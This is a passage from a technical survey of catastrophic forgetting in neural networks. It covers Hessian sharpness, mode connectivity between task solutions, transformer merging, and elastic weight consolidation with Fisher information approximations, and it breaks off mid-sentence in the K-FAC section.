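Sharpness also rose with $\gamma_0$, and it correlated with forgetting across widths and degrees of feature learning. The hypothesis thus seems to hold beyond the conditions under which it was derived, but the correlation is hard to interpret. The paper measured sharpness at the end of each task on data from all the tasks so far, whereas the formula needs the curvature of the old loss at the old solution. Forgetting may therefore have caused some of the measured sharpness. Raising $\gamma_0$ also raises the learning rate in proportion to $\gamma_0^2$, so the displacement probably changed too. Above a $\gamma_0$ of about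 0.2, the sum of the combined loss's eigenvalues was negative, which cannot happen at a minimum. The paper describes its curvature results as preliminary.

### When the slope has not vanished

Training often stops before the gradient reaches zero, particularly in flat directions, where gradient descent is slow. In a direction with curvature 0.01, a leftover slope of 0.1 changes the loss by 0.1 over a distance of 1, twenty times the 0.005 from the curvature. If training on the new task moves the weights down this slope, it improves performance on the old task.

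Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both terms in small networks that learned one two-class image task and then another. In one setting, each task had its own outputs and forgetting was slow. In the other, the tasks shared their outputs and forgetting was fast. Kwapong calculated the terms after 20 steps on the new task and compared their absolute sizes:

| Old task | Slope's share, slow forgetting | Slope's share, fast forgetting |
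|---|---|---|
| Well learned (97–99% accuracy) | 25–35% | 10–12% |
| Half learned (78% accuracy) | 57% | 23% |

The slope term's share of 25 to 35% is too large to ignore when estimating how much a network will forget, but it matters less for predicting which networks will forget more. In the slow setting with well-learned tasks, the curvature term after 20 steps had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 with final forgetting, while the slope term had almost no predictive value. With the half-learned task, the slope term was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.17 for the curvature term. Dropping the slope term when ranking networks is therefore reasonable if they are well trained, but not if they are still improving on the old task.

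### Largest eigenvalue, trace and directional curvature

The formula uses the directional curvature, which is unknown until training on the new task has produced a displacement. To predict forgetting in advance, researchers have to use something else, usually the largest eigenvalue or the trace. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and dividing it by the number of parameters gives the average directional curvature over random directions.

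These measures can differ enormously. Take a network with a million parameters whose Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 10 and is otherwise zero. The trace is 1,000, so the average directional curvature is 0.001. The formula then gives the following costs for a displacement of length 1:

| Direction of the displacement | Directional curvature | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Along a sharp eigenvector | 10 | 5 |
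| Random | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| A thousand times more costly than random | 1 | 0.5 |
| In the null space | 0 | 0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested treating the displacement as random with respect to the old task's eigenvectors. If it were random, the trace should predict forgetting better than the largest eigenvalue, and the bound should be very loose in a large network. The bound is loose, but the displacement is far from random.

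Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured how the updates for a new task lined up with the old task's sharp directions. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the first update lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions. They express forgetting as a product of three factors:

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\;\alpha\;\|\Delta\|^2\;\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{n}.$$

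The last factor is the trace divided by the number of parameters $n$, and $\alpha$ is the alignment, which is 1 for a typical random displacement. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was on the order of 1,000, as in the third row of the table. Without such strong alignment, forgetting would have been negligible. The alignment appeared in three types of image network, even when the old task was to classify images and the new task was to judge the sentiment of sentences.

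Peng and colleagues argue that training on the old task leaves each weight matrix dominated by a few directions. Gradients for the new task pass through the same matrices, so they fall in the same small subspace as the old task's sharp directions. The proof covers only the first step of training in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. The effect disappears with a single layer, so linear regression can miss an important cause of forgetting in deep networks. In *Structural Origins of Catastrophic Forgetting in Self-Supervised Continual Learning*, Huang (2026) also found that forgetting correlated with alignment in networks that learn from images without labels.

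When an algorithm restricts training to a chosen subspace, the worst case is the largest directional curvature within that subspace, which *PLATE* (2026) calls the restricted curvature. It is never higher than the largest eigenvalue, and it can be far lower if the subspace leaves out the sharp directions. But it is hard to estimate reliably without data from the old task.

### When the displacement is too long

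A Hessian describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. For example, if the loss along one direction is $0.005x^2 + x^4$, its curvature at zero is 0.01, so the quadratic approximation predicts forgetting of 0.005 at $x = 1$, but the true value is 1.005. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend the approximation with evidence that the loss of an overparameterised network is almost convex around its minima, but the approximation fails in this example even though the loss is convex everywhere. Low curvature therefore doesn't guarantee little forgetting when the weights move further. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the same caveat about its own attempts to reduce curvature in language models.

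In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the quadratic estimate followed the rise in the old task's loss early in training on the new task. Later, higher-order terms also contributed. An estimate from the slope alone captured little of the rise and sometimes predicted that the old task's loss would fall.

Kwapong found that the distance the parameters moved mattered more than how much detail was known about the curvature. On MNIST, the curvature term's correlation with final forgetting was 0.84 when forgetting was slow and 0.47 when it was fast. The correlation stayed near 0.8 on the other two datasets with well-learned tasks. Kwapong also tested a warning signal that needs no old data and is calculated from a stored gradient and the 20 sharpest directions at the old solution. It predicted slow forgetting well but did poorly on two of the three datasets when forgetting was fast. Storing 100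 directions instead of 20 hardly helped, because the parameters had left the area that the stored information described.

### Rescaling a network

A different objection is that sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 makes its output ten times larger, and dividing the weights out of it by 10 cancels the change. The network still computes the same function, but its Hessian changes.

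Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this to argue against the idea that flat minima generalise better to new data. They proved that any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent copy whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large trace and largest eigenvalue. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once. Since all the copies make the same predictions, sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises.

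The effect appears even in a network with two positive weights, $a$ and $b$, that outputs $ab$ when its input is 1. In the old task, the target output is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Setting $(a, b)$ to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives zero loss, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second.

The cost of a displacement does not change if we rescale the displacement along with the weights. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of scaling factors, here 10 and 0.1. Rescaling turns the displacement into $D\Delta$ and the Hessian into $D^{-1}HD^{-1}$, so the factors cancel:

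$$(D\Delta)^\top\,(D^{-1}HD^{-1})\,(D\Delta) = \Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

For example, raising $a$ from 1 to 1.1 in the first network increases the loss by 0.005. The matching change in the second network, from 10 to 11, also increases the loss by 0.005.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) extends this to any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at a minimum. The eigenvalues and trace stay the same only if one also converts the metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. *Flatness After All?* (2025) likewise points out that researchers tend to assume the standard metric without saying so.

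Gradient descent, however, does not rescale its steps to match. The gradient shrinks by a factor of 10 where the displacement should grow by a factor of 10. Suppose the new task asks for an output of 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step takes the first network from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and raises the old loss to 0.022. The matching step would take the second network to (11, 0.11), where the old loss is also 0.022, but gradient descent takes it to (10.01, 1.1), where the old loss is about 50. A lower learning rate would prevent the overshoot, but almost all of the change would still be in $b$. In a larger network, such a difference can alter which solution training reaches.

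*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) observes that the argument against Hessian-based sharpness applies equally to gradient-based training. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) rescaled a network in the middle of training, which made sharpness shoot up and the gradients become steep. SGD then lost its perfect fit to the training data before settling back to nearly the same function.

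The objection is therefore weaker for forgetting than for generalisation. Two copies of a network that make identical predictions must generalise equally well, but they can forget different amounts when both are trained further with the same learning rate. The objection is still a good reason not to compare the raw eigenvalues of networks whose weights differ in scale. Mirzadeh and colleagues' stable networks had smaller weights than their plastic ones, so part of the gap between the two groups' eigenvalues may come from scale. *The Importance of Being Lazy* corrects for a related problem. It uses a learning rate that grows with the width of the network, so it multiplies the Hessian by a matching factor before comparing sharpness across widths.

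## Low-loss paths between the solutions of different tasks

Curvature describes the loss around a single solution. To test whether two solutions lie in the same low-loss region, researchers measure the loss along a path between them. Two solutions are mode connected if some path between them has low loss throughout, and linearly mode connected if the straight line between them does. ("Mode" here means a minimum.) The first studies compared networks trained on the same task, which is the simpler case.

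### Curved paths between two solutions of one task

The two-weight network from the previous section shows why the shape of the path matters. Its output is $ab$ and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss. The straight line between them passes through (5.5, 0.55), where the output is 3.025 and the loss is 2.05. But the curve $ab = 1$ also joins the two points, and the loss is zero everywhere along it.

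Two groups found in 2018 that much larger networks behave in a similar way. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, bent the line between two solutions $w_a$ and $w_b$ towards a third point $c$:

$$p(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^2\,w_a + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha^2\,w_b.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, $p(\alpha)$ moves from $w_a$ to $w_b$. Training keeps these two ends fixed and adjusts only $c$. Each training step picks a random $\alpha$, computes the loss of the network at $p(\alpha)$, and changes $c$ to lower that loss. In the two-weight example, setting $c$ to (0.825, 0.0825) keeps the loss below 0.01 along the whole curve.

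This method produced curves of nearly constant loss between 164-layer image classifiers, although the straight lines between them had high loss. Paths made of two straight segments joined at a bend also worked. For a recurrent language model, Garipov and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. It was about 79 at the ends of the path and rose to 616 along the straight line, but only to 84 along the curve.

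*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two arrangements of atoms. The method places a string of intermediate networks between the two solutions and lowers the loss of each by gradient descent, while imaginary springs keep them evenly spaced. If the springs are too stiff, they pull the string straight. The algorithm samples the path most densely where the loss is high, to locate the highest loss along the path.

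Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, point out that this method can fail when the networks in the middle of the initial line are too poor to repair. Their algorithm moves from one solution to the other in small steps. After each step, it rescales the weights to undo the shrinkage that averaging causes, then trains briefly to bring the loss back down. It found low-loss paths between independently trained networks of three types, although for the two larger types it had to move the layers in a carefully chosen order.

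Tian and colleagues conclude that the whole low-loss region is connected, but their experiments support this only for the networks they tested, and it is not true of every network. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove that the exact minimisers of a linear network can form separate pieces, $2^{l-1}$ of them for $l$ layers with invertible square weight matrices. The minimisers of the two-weight network form two pieces, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. A path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must pass through a point where one weight is zero, and the loss there is 0.5. The low-loss region therefore has two pieces if the loss threshold is below 0.5 and one otherwise.

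### Straight lines and shared early training

A straight line is a stricter test than a curve, because nothing along it can adapt to the loss. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used it to measure how much the randomness of SGD affects where training ends. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and trained both copies to the end on the same data in different random orders. They then measured the loss barrier between the two results. One common definition is

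$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)w_a+\alpha w_b\big) - (1-\alpha)L(w_a) - \alpha L(w_b)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss at a point on the line, and the other two give the loss that point would have if the loss changed linearly from one end to the other. Some researchers instead subtract the average of the two end losses, and others subtract the higher one. The choice matters when the end losses differ. If the loss rises linearly from 1 to 3, the barrier is 0 with this formula or the higher end loss, but 1 with the average.

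According to the summary in *Model Merging* (2026), standard image networks become stable early in training. If a network is copied after that point, both copies end in the same linearly connected region, even if they are trained on the data in different orders. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) states that the copies usually have to share about the first 10% of training.

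Singh and colleagues also watched the barriers form by copying a small ResNet at different points in its training on CIFAR-10. When they made the copies at the start, a wide ridge of high error separated them throughout. When they waited for one or two passes through the data, the copies first descended together, and a lower ridge appeared between them within another 10 to 20 passes. When they waited for 15 passes, little more than a bump separated the copies. Singh and colleagues compare training to walking down a foggy mountainside, where two walkers who separate near the top may come down on opposite sides of a high ridge, while two who separate lower down will probably stay on the same side. The analogy describes the barriers better than it explains them, and in 2026 ICML's invited talk *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* still left a mathematical definition of the ridges to future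 work.

The same analysis relates the height of a barrier to distance and curvature. Let $\Delta$ be the vector from one solution to the other, and suppose the Hessian $H$ is similar at both. The predicted barrier at the midpoint is then

$$B \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,\Delta^\top H\Delta,$$

a quarter of what the second-order formula predicts for forgetting over the same displacement. In the ResNet experiments, the predictions were roughly the right size.

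The formula is still only a rule of thumb, even for solutions that are close together. The loss $(x^2-d^2)^2$ has minima at $d$ and $-d$ with a barrier of $d^4$ between them, but the formula gives $4d^4$, however small $d$ is. If the curvature were constant from one minimum to the other, $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ would have to be zero. The loss can rise above the straight line between its end values only if it curves downwards somewhere in between, and the Hessian at a minimum does not measure the curvature elsewhere on the path.

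*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), gives a more general bound. The loss at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two end losses by at most $\tfrac{1}{8}\beta\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature, up or down, on the line. Copies that share their early training usually end closer together, so the bound is lower for them. Zhao and colleagues find a similar dependence on distance. If a curve of constant loss joins two solutions, bends only gently and does not double back, then the straight line stays close to the curve, and the gap between them grows with the square of the distance between the solutions.

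If two solutions can be arbitrarily far apart, the loss barrier on the straight line between them can be arbitrarily high. In the two-weight network, the midpoint between (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) has a loss of about 300, even though the curve $ab=1$ connects the two points at zero loss. Zhao and colleagues prove that the barrier is likewise unbounded in any network whose last two layers allow this kind of rescaling.

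### Barriers that come from the order of the units

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier between them. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of its input by adding the outputs of two ReLU units, one with an input weight of 1 that responds to positive inputs and one with an input weight of −1 that responds to negative inputs. Swapping the units changes the input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) but leaves the function the same. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives input weights of (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

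Independently trained networks have this problem in every hidden layer, since nothing determines which unit learns which feature. To remove it, an algorithm scores how similar each unit of one network is to each unit of the other, finds the best one-to-one matching, and reorders one network's units to match the other's before drawing the line. Zhao and colleagues recount a conjecture by Rahim Entezari and colleagues that all solutions found by SGD are linearly connected once their units are matched.

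Reordering units is not enough for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because their weights can change in many more ways without affecting the output. Their attention layers contain several parallel "heads", which can swap places. Each head multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, so any invertible change to one can be undone in the other. The vectors passed between layers can also rotate, as long as every layer's weights rotate to match.

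Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, start by matching units and heads. They then use gradient descent to learn the rotations and other continuous changes, applying them to both networks so as to lower the loss at random points on the line between them. They tested this on pairs of language models with the same architecture, including Pythia models trained on two versions of one dataset and a pair from the OLMo family:

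| Pair of models | Barrier without alignment | After matching weights | After learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Li and Shen describe the barrier for the 160-million-parameter models as near zero, but a barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity by about a fifth. The OLMo barrier more than quadruples it. Evidently, size alone does not determine how well two models align.

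The low Pythia barriers understate how much perplexity rises along the path. Li and Shen learned the alignment on text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on held-out text from the same collection. For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity is about 13 at the ends, falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line, and then rises to 15.7 in the middle. The dip suggests that the alignment partly adapted the mixed models to WikiText. The peak is about 2.7 above the ends but 6 above the lowest point.

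The mixed models also did worse on other tests. On a science quiz, the original 1-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 84% of the questions correctly, the aligned mixture answered 64%, and the mixture without alignment answered 36%.

Some barriers reflect differences in what networks have learned rather than in how their weights are arranged. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues in which a lack of linear connectivity indicated that two networks relied on different attributes of their inputs.

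### Joint and sequential solutions

Sequential training avoids the ordering problem at the outset because the network starts the second task with its hidden units already in place. Mirzadeh and colleagues took advantage of this in their 2020 study of linear mode connectivity by first training a network on task 1, reaching $w_1$. They then trained one copy of this network on task 2 alone, reaching $w_2$, and another on both tasks together, reaching a joint solution. Joint training normally starts from random parameters, but starting both copies at $w_1$ removed one possible reason for the two solutions to differ.

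The two-valley example from the first section has the arrangement they were looking for, with a low-loss line from the joint solution to each task's own solution. The first task's solution is (0, 0), the second's is (3, 5), and the joint solution is near (0, 5). Moving in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0, 5) raises the old loss only to 0.125, and moving from (3, 5) to (0, 5) raises the new loss only to 0.045. But on the direct line from (0, 0) to (3, 5), the old loss climbs to 450.

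Mirzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern on Rotated MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. The loss on task 1 stayed low along the line from $w_1$ to the joint solution but rose along the line from $w_1$ to $w_2$. The loss on task 2 stayed low along the line from $w_2$ to the joint solution. The pattern continued as they added tasks, up to five in this experiment.

The rise between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is unsurprising, since forgetting task 1 means having a high loss on it. The low-loss line from $w_1$ to the joint solution is more informative. Counting parameters cannot show whether a shared solution is reachable, but in these experiments a network could have moved in a straight line from $w_1$ to a solution of both tasks with little forgetting along the way.

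### Why distance and similarity miss the difference

After five tasks, the sequentially trained network was closer to $w_1$ than the jointly trained one, yet it had forgotten much more. As in the second-order formula, the direction of the displacement from $w_1$ affected forgetting more than its length did.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also compared what the networks' hidden layers computed, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes the activations of two networks on the same examples, arranged in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per example, and calculates

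$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the activations are the same.

The sequential and joint solutions had roughly the same CKA similarity to $w_1$, and the paper is inconsistent about which was slightly higher, so CKA did not usefully separate them. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that CKA changes little when training on each task is short, even if accuracy on old tasks collapses. CKA can miss forgetting partly because rotating all of a layer's activations leaves the score unchanged, even though the next layer's weights are fitted to the original directions and may then give wrong answers.

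### The Hessian test

If the loss on task 1 stays low along the whole line from $w_1$ to the joint solution, the line should start in a direction of low curvature. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on Rotated MNIST. They estimated the 50 largest eigenvalues of task 1's Hessian at $w_1$ and their eigenvectors. They measured the cosine of the angle between each eigenvector and two directions, the one from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and the one from $w_1$ to the joint solution. A cosine near zero means the direction is almost perpendicular to the eigenvector.

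As expected, with five passes through the data per task, the direction to $w_2$ overlapped with the sharpest eigenvectors, while the direction to the joint solution was almost perpendicular to all of them. Forgetting seemed to be caused by moving in a sharp direction.

With 20 passes per task, the difference disappeared, and neither direction overlapped with the sharpest eigenvectors. The network at $w_2$ had still forgotten task 1, while the joint solution had not. Starting in a direction of low curvature is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that the curvature rose before the parameters reached $w_2$, whereas the joint solutions lay within the area where the second-order approximation held.

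A simpler explanation may be that the test covered only 50 of about 90,000 directions, and a direction perpendicular to all 50 can still have some curvature. If the directional curvature is 0.01, the second-order formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.5 over a displacement of length 10, but 12.5 over a length of 50. Measuring the directional curvature would show how much of the forgetting the formula can account for, which the cosines alone cannot show. Either way, a method that only avoids a few dozen of the sharpest directions at the old solution can still allow a lot of forgetting.

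### When the straight lines break

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tested when the pattern fails. On Split CIFAR-100, starting joint training from a different random initialisation instead of $w_1$ produced a high-loss barrier between $w_1$ and the joint solution. This fits the results on shared early training, since $w_1$ otherwise serves as the common starting point. On MNIST, loss stayed low along the line even with different starting points, so the starting point seems to matter less for easier tasks.

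The tasks also had to have something in common. In another experiment, task 1 was MNIST and task 2 was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. As Mirzadeh and colleagues added more noise to the clothing images, or gave more of them random labels, a barrier grew between the joint solution and $w_2$. A network can learn random labels only by memorising individual images, and two networks may do that in different ways.

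These tests provide less evidence about the line from $w_1$, which matters more for remembering task 1. Tasks also don't have to look alike to share a solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues learned up to 50 tasks of Permuted MNIST, in which the shuffled images have no visible strokes in common. They used MC-SGD, an algorithm that trains on the lines themselves and is described in a later section.

Joint training also needs data covering the whole of the old task. When Mirzadeh and colleagues left all of task 1's examples of a few digits out of the joint training set, the loss on task 1 rose along the line from $w_1$, presumably because the network forgot the missing digits. Replay with a very small store may have the same problem, since the store may leave out some kinds of examples altogether.

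### Low loss on mixed data

Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, distinguish two kinds of connectivity between networks trained on different tasks, according to which loss stays low along the line between them. Global connectivity means that the loss on a mixture of both tasks' data does not rise, and task-specific connectivity means that neither task's own loss rises.

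Global connectivity is much easier to achieve. Suppose that, at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the loss is $\alpha$ on task 1 and $1-\alpha$ on task 2. The loss on an equal mixture of the tasks is then 0.5 everywhere on the line, so the networks are globally connected. But the loss on task 1 rises from 0 to 1 along the way, so the average loss can stay constant even when one task is completely forgotten.

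Lotfi and colleagues tested experts based on Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each expert was a small set of additional weights, trained on its own task while the original model stayed fixed. The loss on the mixed data showed no barrier along the straight line from one expert to another. For several pairs of tasks, however, choosing the right expert for each input gave a lower loss than any mixture on the line.

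The same weakness appeared in a larger comparison by Lotfi and colleagues, who combined ten experts, each trained on a cluster of similar tasks, and tested the results on 256 tasks. Averaging the experts' weights gave a higher loss than averaging their predictions, even when the researchers tuned each expert's contribution to the weights. The best method that worked without being given the task was routing, which mixed the weights differently for each input.

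Lotfi and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts lack task-specific connectivity. The evidence is indirect, because they plot the loss along the lines between experts only for mixed data. Weight averaging also did better than a single expert trained on all 256 tasks, possibly because a single small set of weights had too little capacity for so many tasks.

Forgetting concerns the loss on each task, so that is what to check along a path between solutions. Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted each task's loss separately, so their results are better evidence for a shared low-loss region than a flat average loss would be.

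### Pretrained language models

Most language models learn new tasks by fine-tuning, which means further training a model already pretrained on large amounts of text. Song and Zheng call this shared starting point the most important reason the resulting models connect. Qin, Qian and colleagues tested it mainly on T5, a Google language model, in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022).

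When two copies of a network were fine-tuned on the same task with the data in different orders, performance stayed high along the straight line between their weights. It also stayed high when each copy trained on a different half of the dataset, so the connection did not depend on the copies memorising the same examples.

Straight paths were less reliable for adapters, which are small modules inserted into an otherwise frozen model. If two sets of adapters started from different random values, performance dropped sharply along the straight line between them, even though both used the same pretrained model. A curve found with the method of Garipov and colleagues joined them without a significant drop.

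Qin and colleagues also followed the line between two models that had learned the same kind of task from different data. Both datasets, MNLI and ANLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another. From the MNLI model to the ANLI model, accuracy on MNLI fell almost steadily and accuracy on ANLI rose, and neither dropped below the lower of its two endpoint values. The examples lost first tended to be those that had been hard to learn, and the easy ones lasted longest. A network may lose examples in a different order during training than along this straight line.

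A model fine-tuned on MNLI did no better than guessing on an unrelated task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and a model fine-tuned on the reviews did no better than guessing on MNLI. To see how pretraining affected this, Qin and colleagues pretrained another model, RoBERTa, from scratch and fine-tuned copies from several stages. With more pretraining, the stretch of the line between the two solutions where models did well on both tasks generally grew wider. After 60,000 steps, no model on the line did badly on both.

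This suggests that pretraining brings the good regions of different tasks closer together, so fine-tuning doesn't have to move as far to reach a setting that works for both. Qin and colleagues did not set a threshold for good performance, so their plots show that the overlap grows, but not how well a model in the middle of it would perform on either task.

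## Penalising movement away from old solutions

The second-order formula predicts how much a displacement will raise an old task's loss. A learner can add this prediction to the new task's loss and minimise the two together. It then needs to keep only the old solution $w_1$ and a description of the curvature there. The loss for training on the new task becomes

$$L_2(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(w-w_1)^\top H\,(w-w_1).$$

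The second term is a quadratic penalty centred on $w_1$. It rises steeply in the old task's sharp directions and gently in its flat ones. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. In the two-valley example, the old loss is quadratic, so the penalty reproduces it exactly. With $\lambda = 1$, training settles at the joint solution near (0, 5) instead of continuing slowly towards (3, 5).

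This is a soft constraint, because a large enough improvement on the new task can outweigh the penalty for any movement.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known penalty of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They derive it from probability theory. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the data of the old and new tasks. The posterior $p(w \mid D_1)$ is the probability of each parameter setting given the old data. If the two datasets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

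$$\log p(w \mid D_1, D_2) = \log p(D_2 \mid w) + \log p(w \mid D_1) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is minus the total loss on the new data. The second contains all the relevant information from the old data, so a learner that had this term would no longer need those data.

The exact posterior of a neural network is far too complicated to store. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian distribution centred on $w_1$, whose logarithm is quadratic:

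$$\log p(w \mid D_1) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w_1)^\top \Lambda\,(w-w_1).$$

$\Lambda$ is the Hessian of the total old loss plus a contribution from the prior. Reversing the signs turns the Gaussian into the bowl. The derivation also implies that if $L_1$ and $L_2$ are averages over $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples, $\lambda$ should be $N_1/N_2$, or 1 for tasks of equal size, though in practice researchers tune it.

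EWC also drops all interactions between parameters and keeps one curvature value, $F_i$, for each:

$$L_2(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{1,i})^2.$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare this to tying each parameter to its old value with a spring of stiffness $F_i$. On Permuted MNIST, springs of equal stiffness reduced forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new task without forgetting the old one.

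"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) by training one network on ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. Scores for each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC, the total across all ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. Short-term replay and a few parameters specific to each game also helped it.

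### Fisher information and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The stiffness $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x,\,w_1)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,w)}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=w_1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The inputs $x$ come from the old data, and the labels $y$ are sampled from the network's own predicted probabilities. The formula averages the squared slopes of the loss, and this average measures curvature. For example, suppose a two-class network gives one label a probability of 0.9. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's raw score has size 0.1 for that label and 0.9 for the other. The average squared slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is also the second derivative of the loss.

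For a standard classifier with cross-entropy loss, the Fisher information matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top H_{\text{out}}\,J\right].$$

$J$ contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_{\text{out}}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. $G$ omits the part of the Hessian that comes from the outputs' second derivatives with respect to the parameters. That part vanishes when the network fits its data perfectly, so $G$ and the Hessian are almost equal near a good minimum.

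Elsewhere, $G$ has the advantage that its eigenvalues are never negative. A bowl built from a Hessian with negative eigenvalues, which have been measured in large language models, would reward some movements away from $w_1$. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to use $G$ for models whose training stopped early. It subtracts the first-order effect of changes in the outputs from the change in the old loss, which leaves a quadratic form in $G$ with no slope term. The slope can still affect the old loss itself.

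Many programs use cheaper versions of the Fisher information. The "empirical" version uses only the true label, which gives 0.01 instead of 0.09 in the example above. Others combine the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so slopes of opposite sign cancel. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared these versions on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes with task labels given:

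| Fisher information | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 69.5% |
| Exact, all training images | 84.9% |
| Exact, 500 images | 84.6% |
| True labels only | 83.3% |
| True labels, whole batches | 83.4% |

The exact calculation did best, but its lead of about 1.6 points is modest given standard errors of roughly 0.7. Using fewer images saved time and reduced accuracy only slightly. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids the separate calculation by reusing the running averages of squared gradients that some optimisers already keep. This worked significantly better than penalising movement equally in every parameter.

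### When the diagonal misleads

A diagonal penalty is accurate only if the old task's valley runs along the parameter axes. Suppose the old loss is $2.5(a-b)^2$, with a solution at (0, 0). Its Hessian is

$$H = 5\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The valley floor runs diagonally, along $a = b$. Keeping only the diagonal entries gives both parameters a stiffness of 5, whichever way they move together:

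| Move | True rise in the old loss | Diagonal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| (1, −1) | 10 | 5 |

If a new task has loss $2.5(a-1)^2$, the point (1, 1) solves both tasks, and a penalty with the full Hessian leads to it. With the diagonal penalty, $b$ stays at 0 because the new task's loss doesn't depend on it. At $\lambda = 1$, $a$ stops at 0.5, where each task has a loss of 0.625. Raising $\lambda$ to 9 lowers the old task's loss to 0.025 but raises the new task's loss to 2.025. No value of $\lambda$ brings both losses near zero.

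### Kronecker factors

The full matrix would solve this problem, but it is too large to store for a real network. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps the interactions within each layer in a compressed form.

Consider a layer that multiplies its inputs $a$ by a weight matrix. For one example, the slope for the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$ is $g_i a_j$, where $g_i$ is the slope with respect to that unit's total input. The curvature linking this weight to the one from input $l$ to unit $k$ is therefore the average of $g_i g_k a_j a_l$. K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

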